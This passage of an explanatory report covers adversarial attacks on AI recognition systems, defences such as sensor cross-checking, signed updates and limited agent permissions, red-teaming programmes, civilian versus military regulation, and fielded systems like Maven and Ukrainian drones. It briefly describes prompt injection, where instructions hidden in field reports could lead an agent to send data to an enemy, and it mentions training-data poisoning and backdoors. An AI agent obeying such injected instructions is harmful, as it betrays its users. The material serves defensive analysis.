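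The protection from adding a second kind of sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an enemy can fool either sensor half the time, independently of the other. If the system reports a target only when both sensors detect one, a decoy works 25% of the time, but hiding a real target works 75% of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough. If the system needs only one detection, a decoy works 75% of the time and hiding a real target works 25% of the time. Designers therefore have to decide whether false targets or missed targets are worse.

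Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested cross-checking with data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth in England. The boat had a camera, a radar and a receiver for AIS, the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate model detected vessels in each source. The system then made three checks:

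- whether the other sources also showed a vessel
- whether the positions matched
- whether the size in the AIS message fitted the radar echo.

The last check should catch an attacker who broadcasts a false location for an oil tanker and puts a buoy there to produce an echo. Each check raised or lowered the system's confidence score by a fixed amount. The system showed operators the new score instead of deleting suspicious vessels.

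The researchers tested the system on 300 scenes without an attack and 100 for each kind of attack. They measured the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth, counting a real vessel as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Test | Separate models | With cross-checks | Alternative defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Altered pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
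| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

Cross-checking completely defeated the attacks that used a camera patch or a single false signal, because no other source confirmed them. It also improved performance even when there was no attack, which adversarial training rarely does. But it only partly countered attacks with three or five false signals, probably because some of the signals appeared to confirm one another.

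JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked better against altered pixels. Walter and colleagues warn that it could also erase small, distant boats, and that other researchers have made adversarial images that still work after compression.

The attackers in this study tried to fool the individual models, not the cross-checks. Given the history of other defences, the two perfect scores would probably fall against someone who knew about the checks and could attack several sources together. The study also tested only false vessels, not attempts to hide real ones. In use, the system might wrongly deduct confidence points from a real boat with no AIS transmitter and a weak radar echo.

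The checks increased processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds per scene. That is acceptable for most ships, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel more than 8 metres in 0.28 seconds. For many systems, buying and maintaining the extra sensors would be a bigger burden than the slower processing.

A system can also check whether a target behaves in a physically possible way. If a truck appears to move 2 km in ten seconds, either the detection or the position is wrong. This check takes little computation and catches crude spoofing, but an attacker can evade it by moving a false target slowly and smoothly.

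### Protecting data, updates and permissions

None of these defences helps much if an attacker has already tampered with the model. Developers can make tampering harder by recording where each training file came from and storing its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before each training run, software recalculates the hashes and rejects files that don't match. This check catches later changes but not a file that was already poisoned when it arrived. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough in the experiments described earlier, so checking a random sample of a huge web dataset would almost certainly miss them.

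Some defences also work on the model. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to training labels, to prove that changing a limited number of them couldn't have altered a particular answer. Other methods try to detect or remove poisoned data and backdoors, but don't prove that they work. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken these too.

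Digital signatures protect updates from tampering. The developer signs each new version with a secret key, and every device uses a matching public key to check the signature before installing it. If someone has changed even one coefficient, the check fails. Signing takes little computation and is effective against an attacker who intercepts an update, but not against one who steals the key or poisons the model before the developer signs it. A valid signature also doesn't show that the update works properly. It wouldn't have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike update, which came from the company itself.

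For language-model agents, limiting permissions is probably the most useful protection, because no filter reliably stops instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. An agent that summarises field reports needs to read them, but it doesn't need to send email or run commands. Without those permissions, a report containing hidden instructions could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the agent send the other reports to an enemy. Limiting permissions also limits what the agent can do. Allowing risky actions with a person's approval restores some of its usefulness, although someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

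#### Fallback and recovery

A system also needs a way to keep working after an attack succeeds. The monitors and fallbacks described earlier can switch a suspect model off, but the team then has to repair it. A recovery plan should include:

- a trusted earlier version that devices can reinstall quickly
- logs of the model's inputs and answers, stored where an attacker can't alter them
- a clean dataset for retraining
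- practice in using all three.

If the team has records showing which source contained the poison, it can remove that source and retrain. Without them, it may have to discard far more data. Researchers have also broken defences meant to make a model "unlearn" data without retraining. Going back to an earlier version of the model can restore old weaknesses, so the team has to test that version against current attacks.

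MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies* describes a similar approach for national security systems, which combines classifiers, detectors and people so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses.

### Red teams for military AI

A red team attacks a system as a real opponent would, and can choose the easiest way in. For example, it might jam the radio link instead of attacking the recognition model.

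In 2019, DARPA began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which paid for research on defences and for tools to test them. These tools included Armory, a public test bed that lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences. This helped address the problem of developers testing their own defences too gently, but most of GARD's work took place on computers or in controlled conditions.

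Its successor, SABER, is meant to test complete systems in more realistic conditions. DARPA says that many of the known attacks have not been demonstrated in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Fielded systems might be safer than laboratory results suggest, as some of the commercial cars were, or they might have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

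SABER's red team will use cyberattacks, electronic warfare, physical objects and attacks on the model. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers hadn't fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm". The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team has to consider effects on several sensors. It will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much secrecy helps protect them.

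DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from these tests. Their design is sensible because it covers attackers who adapt and attacks that work outdoors, which most studies of defences leave out. The tests could still miss weaknesses that an enemy with more time would find.

### Which measures suit which attacker?

Adversarial training makes the most sense when an attacker can control every pixel, as when someone uploads a picture to an online identity check. The operator of such a service should also limit repeated attempts, because recent black-box attacks typically need hundreds. A limit of ten per account would force an attacker to open dozens of accounts.

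For a surveillance drone, protection against netting, decoys and jamming is a higher priority than adversarial training against tiny pixel changes. Adding a second kind of sensor and training on images of real camouflage would probably give more protection for the same money.

Certification suits a model that makes a few important decisions, has several seconds for each, and faces a realistic threat from small digital changes to its inputs. Few recognition systems in use meet these conditions. File hashes, signed updates and narrow permissions require so few resources by comparison that almost any deployed system should have them, even if its owner doesn't expect a sophisticated attacker.

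## How do the requirements on civilian products and military systems differ?

Civilian rules mainly aim to keep a product's risk to the public low, and a civilian product can often stop when it can't work safely. Military rules accept more risk to complete a mission, but they require tests against an enemy who adapts. Military developers also have far less data from real use. All of these differences have exceptions, and armed forces now buy commercial models built for civilian customers.

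### A car's camera and a tank's sensor

A car's driver-assistance camera and a tank's target-recognition sensor do much the same job in very different circumstances. The camera sits behind the windscreen, detects vehicles and pedestrians, and makes the car brake if the driver doesn't. The sensor finds vehicles in thermal video and labels them for the crew, who decide whether to fire.

| | Driver-assistance camera | Target-recognition sensor |
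|---|---|---|
| Expected opponent | Usually none | An enemy who studies the sensor and adapts |
| Available data | Video from ordinary journeys in many countries | Few images of enemy equipment, mostly from peacetime |
| Feedback from use | Frequent, from drivers' reactions and crash reports | Rare, because often nobody can check what it missed |
| Connectivity | Usually good, and rarely essential | Unreliable, because the enemy may jam it |
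| Safe fallback | Warn the driver, slow down and stop | The crew's own eyes, while under fire |
| Cost of a miss | A collision | The loss of the tank and its crew |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless braking, sometimes a rear-end collision | Wasted time, or an attack on civilians or friendly troops |
| Who accepts the risk | The manufacturer, within limits set by regulators | Senior officials and commanders |
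| Who tests | The manufacturer, and in Europe an approval authority too | The developer, then military testers and typical users |
| After a failure | Recall, lawsuits and public reports | An internal investigation, often secret, while units may have to keep using the system |

The most important difference is probably the fallback. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in five seconds and 75 metres. Slowing down usually makes a collision less likely and less severe, although stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing. But a tank that stops in the open is easier to hit. An anti-tank missile flying at 200 metres per second covers 2 km in ten seconds, so a crew whose sensor has just failed has very little time to find the launcher by eye.

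The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a fallback for weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Breaking off protects bystanders but may leave the enemy free to shoot, and getting more input requires a working radio link. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, most of today's drones and other uncrewed vehicles fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose that link.

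The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Few civilian regulators would accept this definition, which doesn't require getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

#### Setting the alarm threshold

The cost of each kind of error determines how confident a system should be before it acts. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, acting does less harm on average than not acting when the probability that the detection is correct is greater than

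*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If hitting a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever the probability of hitting one is above about 2%. But a carmaker might set the threshold higher, because drivers may switch the feature off if it often brakes needlessly. The harm from each error changes little across most journeys, so one factory setting can serve most drivers.

For a tank crew, the relative harm of a mistaken shot and a missed enemy can change within an hour. If they are equally bad, the confidence threshold is 50%. On a road full of refugees, where a mistaken shot might be 19 times as bad, it is 95%. The crew therefore needs to be able to adjust the threshold, and the model's confidence has to be well calibrated in both situations. This calculation is only a guide to the sensor's settings, because the law of war forbids attacks on civilians however the harms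 compare.

### Why are military data scarce?

Carmakers can record ordinary traffic every day, but armed forces can't photograph an enemy's equipment whenever they like. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and Johnson (2019) considered an extreme case, in which a country tries to find and destroy all of an enemy's mobile nuclear missile launchers. Pictures of commercial trucks are plentiful, but pictures of launchers are much rarer and might not include every model.

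This imbalance makes a model more likely to miss launchers. Suppose 1 training image in 100 shows a launcher and the rest show trucks, and a certain outline is ten times as common among launchers as among trucks. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a vehicle with this outline is a launcher are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will therefore label every such vehicle a truck.

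Scarce data also make the model hard to test. If it makes 100 false alarms on 10,000 pictures of trucks, testers know its false-alarm rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. But if they have only 30 pictures of launchers and the model finds 27, its true detection rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The test therefore measures misses much less precisely than false alarms, even though misses could be the more serious error.

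Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily in training, or add synthetic images of launchers. Loss and Johnson warn that synthetic images would cause more false alarms, because the model would mistake similar-looking trucks for launchers. However, realistic synthetic images could reduce both missed launchers and false alarms, but developers need real pictures to check how realistic the images are.

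An image may also not show what a vehicle is for. Two vehicles can look alike even though only one carries a nuclear missile, and more images won't help distinguish them if the difference isn't visible.

#### Secrecy and wartime conditions

Secrecy limits the supply of military data. An enemy hides its equipment, and a country's own classification rules keep military images from many of the researchers who could use them. Some equipment also behaves differently in war. For example, armed forces keep certain radar modes in reserve so that nobody can record them in peacetime. Exercises can fill some of the gaps, such as a lack of cold-weather images, but they can't show how a particular enemy will disguise its vehicles after learning what the sensor detects.

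Feedback from use is also scarcer for military systems. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the carmaker may be able to recover the recording and label the mistake. If a tank's sensor misses a hidden vehicle, the crew may never find out. A surprise attack on every launcher would happen at most once, so nobody could check the model against an earlier attack, as Loss and Johnson point out.

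They concluded that AI would not undermine nuclear deterrence in the foreseeable future. Some of their reasons are out of date, such as the claim that AI can't learn rich concepts from a few examples. Their point about validation holds up much better. An excellent model might find every launcher, but the attacker would have no good way to confirm this beforehand, and one surviving launcher could be enough for retaliation.

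#### What civilian data can and can't replace

In *A Survey of Object-Detection Datasets Applied to Defense Environments*, Jeong and Noh, who work for a South Korean defence agency, looked for substitutes among ten public image datasets. The datasets include aerial photographs, images of ships, and images from synthetic aperture radar, which works through cloud and in darkness.

Some of the ten datasets are surprisingly useful. One has about 3,800 images showing 20 types of military aircraft. Another has 17,573 labelled ships in 50 categories, including submarines, destroyers and frigates. But tanks and armoured vehicles are rare in the aerial datasets, and deliberately hidden equipment is underrepresented. The two radar datasets show mostly civilian ships. Licensing is also an obstacle. Three of the ten datasets allow only academic or non-commercial use, so a defence contractor that used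 them to build a product would probably breach their licences.

Jeong and Noh recommend training a model on civilian images first, then fine-tuning it on the few military images available. This is sensible and matches the evidence on pretrained models described earlier. However, they didn't train any models, so their survey shows which objects the datasets contain but not how well a model trained on them would work. Whatever a team trains on, it should keep some of its real military images for testing, because testing on civilian images won't show how often the model misses a camouflaged tank.

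A country at war can collect the missing data quickly. Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, according to CSIS. Such data are far better than anything from an exercise. But they cover one enemy, one landscape and one period of a fast-changing war, so a model trained on them could fail in other conditions.

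### Civilian rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets unusually explicit technical requirements for high-risk AI systems. They must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article sets no minimum scores, but developers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Systems must also cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and have suitable protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks on the model.

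The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 won't apply directly to either example system. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although regulators must take Article 15 into account when they add AI requirements to those rules. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply to the tank's sensor. A company that sells the same system to civilian customers still has to follow the Act for those sales.

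#### Recalls and liability

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no official approves a new model before it goes on sale. The standards can be very specific, however. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking. A car has to stop for a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness, and it must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it drives between two parked cars.

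After a sale, the regulator relies on recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge, as Waymo had to do with its school-bus fault. Recalls work best for faults that somebody notices, because they depend on crash reports and complaints. These are much easier to collect on public roads than in a war.

People who are injured can also sue. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and awarded about $243 million against the company. New EU liability rules count software as a product and allow claims for harm from a faulty update. They cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

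Soldiers have far fewer legal options than civilians. US courts generally don't let them sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1988 that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. Lawsuits therefore put less pressure on military developers than on carmakers, and more depends on what the government specifies and tests.

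#### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical regulators have had to decide what to do when a developer wants to retrain an approved model. Requiring a new application each time would discourage improvements, but allowing any change would make the original approval almost meaningless.

Since 2022, US law has allowed developers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application for a medical device. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan for a skin-lesion model might allow retraining on images from a new camera, provided the detection rate stays above 90% on a fixed test set. Using the model to diagnose a different disease would need a new application.

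This approach would suit many updates to military AI. It works less well for updates that respond to an enemy, because developers can't list countermeasures they haven't seen.

### Military rules

In the United States, a major weapons programme can't normally go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. The contractor's employees can't help conduct those tests, except in roles they would also have when the system is used in combat. This is stricter than the rules for US carmakers, which test their own products. But the law covers only major programmes, and much military software doesn't fall under it.

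Directive 3000.09 fills part of the gap for weapons. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the military buys them. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. After any later change, they must check that critical safety features still work.

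The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or how capable the opposing side in a test must be. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Testers could satisfy its wording with three scripted exercises or with three months of attacks by a skilled red team.

#### Which systems does the directive cover?

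The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The rules for cars and medical devices have no real equivalent to the condition on enemy countermeasures.

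The same recognition model could come under very different rules depending on where it is used:

- On an unarmed surveillance drone, it is outside the directive altogether.
- In a tank whose crew chooses each target, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but not the senior approvals.
- In a missile that searches for tanks and picks one itself, it usually needs the senior approvals as well.

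A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets that an operator has chosen, even if it is capable of attacking others. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls a lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. CSIS argues that people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions, when the software that assigns their targets may be making the more important decision. It wants the definition to cover that software explicitly.

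The senior review exempts some defensive weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The review therefore had no track record after seven years, though this doesn't prove that anyone evaded the rules, since the weapons of the time may all have been semi-autonomous or exempt. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

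#### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public, so the requirements described here are from the 2023 text. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

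Congress may put some of the requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check performance against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

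The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed its own AI incident reporting programme. Either could give the military some of the feedback that regulators already get from car crashes, if units report honestly and developers see the results.

#### Legal review and Britain's rules

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but its own policy requires legal reviews. When a weapon needs senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding.

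Lawyers reviewing a weapon must decide, among other things, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. For a weapon that recognises targets itself, the answer depends partly on how often, and under what conditions, it confuses a tank with a bus. The legal review is therefore only as reliable as its test evidence, and may have to be repeated if the model is retrained.

Britain has joined the protocol, and in November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published a general policy for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers office software as well as weapons, so it would apply to the unarmed drone that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers to oversee responsible use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Like the US directive, JSP 936 lets each project decide what performance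 is good enough.

### Where the simple contrast fails

Civil aviation has stricter requirements than many military programmes. Its target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies whatever the mission. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead ranks risks by severity and probability, and allows a sufficiently senior official to accept a high risk.

For the most critical functions in airliner software, developers must also run tests showing that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. A neural network's code contains few decisions, so it could pass easily, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of coefficients that the tests don't examine. Civil regulators are therefore cautious about using neural networks for these functions, while a military programme with a safety pilot on board can try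 them much sooner.

Civilian products can have determined opponents too. Banks and identity-checking companies face fraudsters who constantly change their methods, as the 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks showed. These companies have a big advantage over an army because customers usually report stolen money, which lets the companies label their models' mistakes and retrain them.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes both financial fraud detection and face checks that only confirm someone's identity. Article 15's protections against deliberate attack therefore generally won't apply to these uses, which are two of the civilian uses that criminals attack most. Companies in these fields still have a strong financial reason to defend themselves.

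#### Commercial models in military use

Armed forces now buy the same models as everyone else, which is the biggest complication. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. This gets them much better models than most could build themselves. But a developer's tests are evidence about the uses it had in mind, which probably didn't include military tasks such as summarising intercepted radio messages over a jammed connection.

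The same memorandum requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Few commercial developers promise this. A civilian customer can avoid unsuitable conditions or stop using the product, so a developer can reasonably exclude those conditions from its instructions.

Companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirements for it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases by four US agencies, including the Department of Defense. Without requirements, testers can measure how a model performs but can't say whether it passes. None of the four agencies was systematically recording lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked, but all four agreed to start. The sample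 is too small to show how common these problems are.

A ready-made model may also contain a backdoor, and the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that no test can cover every input that might trigger it. Civilian buyers face the same risk, but a foreign government has more reason to plant a backdoor that works in a tank than one that works on a shopping website.

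Control over updates is another source of conflict, because a supplier's change can make the customer's test results out of date. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Freezing the model keeps the test results valid longer but delays fixes for newly discovered weaknesses, so the military would need a way to test and approve urgent updates within days.

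Developers and armed forces may also disagree about which uses of a model to allow. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

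Much of this dispute is about who should decide how the military uses AI, which testing can't settle. But "any lawful use" is far too broad to define operating conditions, because a use can be legal even if nobody has tested the model for it. However the dispute is resolved, the military still has to specify each use, including the conditions, the acceptable error rates and the fallback, and then test the model against that specification.

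## What has happened where armed forces fielded AI quickly?

Armed forces that fielded AI quickly can now plan strikes much faster, but have published very little about how often the results are wrong. US forces used AI-assisted software in almost all of their roughly 13,000 strikes on Iran in 2026, one of which hit a school. The clearest benefit has come in Ukraine, where software helps drones hit targets a person has already chosen.

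### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The first models found vehicles and other objects in the video so analysts didn't have to search every frame. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite images, argues in *Sensing the Threat* that Maven succeeded where four decades of earlier projects had struggled. Pierson credits Maven's narrow task and the engineers who kept improving the models on live mission data.

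The current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. It also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times.

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, so it made about two and a half times as many mistakes. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms, and there is no figure for analysts in the same conditions. The models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon hasn't published newer results.

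Maven's main attraction was speed. Probasco (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. That figure is the corps' own estimate and does not compare accuracy.

#### Strikes on Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a total of 13,500 strikes and reports that Maven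 supported almost all of them.

These totals measure activity. They don't show how many targets were valid, or how many Maven found rather than took from existing lists. If just 1% of the strikes had relied on bad intelligence, 130 would have hit the wrong place. The public can't tell whether the real figure was higher or lower.

Planners can prepare and check a target list long before a war starts, so the first day's total doesn't prove that reviewers were rushed either. Time pressure alone can't easily explain a mistake on the first morning.

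### The Minab school strike

That morning, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Some earlier counts were higher.

#### Why was the school on the target list?

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 a US analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't connected to the military's official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

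The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. The images they used were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had repeatedly ignored prompts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The prompts were built into the software used to develop targets. If this account is right, the software correctly flagged the old intelligence but let planners carry on without rechecking it. The military also has an optional process for checking the intelligence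 behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

#### Was AI to blame?

AI's role in the mistake is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blames over-reliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

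Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the strike on people who had given Maven old data. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026).

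These accounts can all be true, because software can recommend a target from an outdated database entry and a person can then approve it without checking. A more accurate recognition model probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the coordinates came from the database and no model had to recognise the building. Testing the model on labelled images would have missed the fault for the same reason. Testers would have needed to plant outdated entries in the database and see whether anyone caught them before approving a strike.

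#### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the strike on a school in Iran in March, and in May the commander of US forces in the region promised to publish the findings. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. According to Bloomberg, the main inquiry had been almost finished for months by October, but officials planned to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. They still hadn't released it by 26 November.

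A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It found that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

The Pentagon had also reduced the staff who might have caught such a mistake or learned from it. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that the Pentagon had cut its centre for protecting civilians by about 90% and the regional command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

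### AI-assisted drones in Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI for a narrower job, steering small attack drones during the last part of their flight. A pilot usually steers these drones by live video over a radio link. Russian jamming often breaks that link near the target, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows the target from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, even if the link fails.

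Without such help, most of these drones miss. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the British think tank RUSI, estimated that 60–80% of these Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Bondar (2025), in a CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous weapons, reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

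That improvement would save many drones. If each drone has an independent 15% chance of hitting, a crew needs 15 for a 90% chance of at least one hit, compared with two if each has a 75% chance. But Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may have used AI guidance on easier targets or given it to their best pilots.

Finding a target automatically is much harder than following one that a pilot has already found. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Bondar's higher figure is for the easier task of following. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a person.

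#### How quickly do opponents adapt?

A weapon can lose most of its effectiveness within weeks. Patt (2024), of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut the hit rate to 6%. The shells don't use AI, but a recognition model could lose accuracy just as quickly if the enemy found a camouflage that fooled it.

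Ukrainian developers can respond quickly because they work closely with front-line crews and get video of many attacks. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone footage, according to Reuters. US developers have more trouble getting such data. Pierson blames secrecy rules, as well as approval processes that stop developers from updating models quickly.

Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Both sides now fly some on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. The cables limit range and can snag or break, but if they hold, the pilot keeps control until impact.

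### The DASH exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called DASH to test AI planning tools. In the second exercise, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with certain aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute.

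But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The published account doesn't say how many plans had errors. Software teams had only two weeks to build the tools, and Claude said a real system would take longer.

Subtle errors shift the work from planning to checking. If an expert needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their three. The expert could check only the software's top three in 15 minutes, but would then have to trust its ranking. A fair comparison would measure the time until someone has a checked, usable plan.

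The Air Force reported better results from the third exercise, where it said the best AI tool's plans were 97% viable, compared with 48% for those of human staff. This is encouraging and shows that human planners make many mistakes too. But the best of several tools may have done well partly by chance, so the Air Force would need to test it again on new problems.

### Boats and drones that failed in tests

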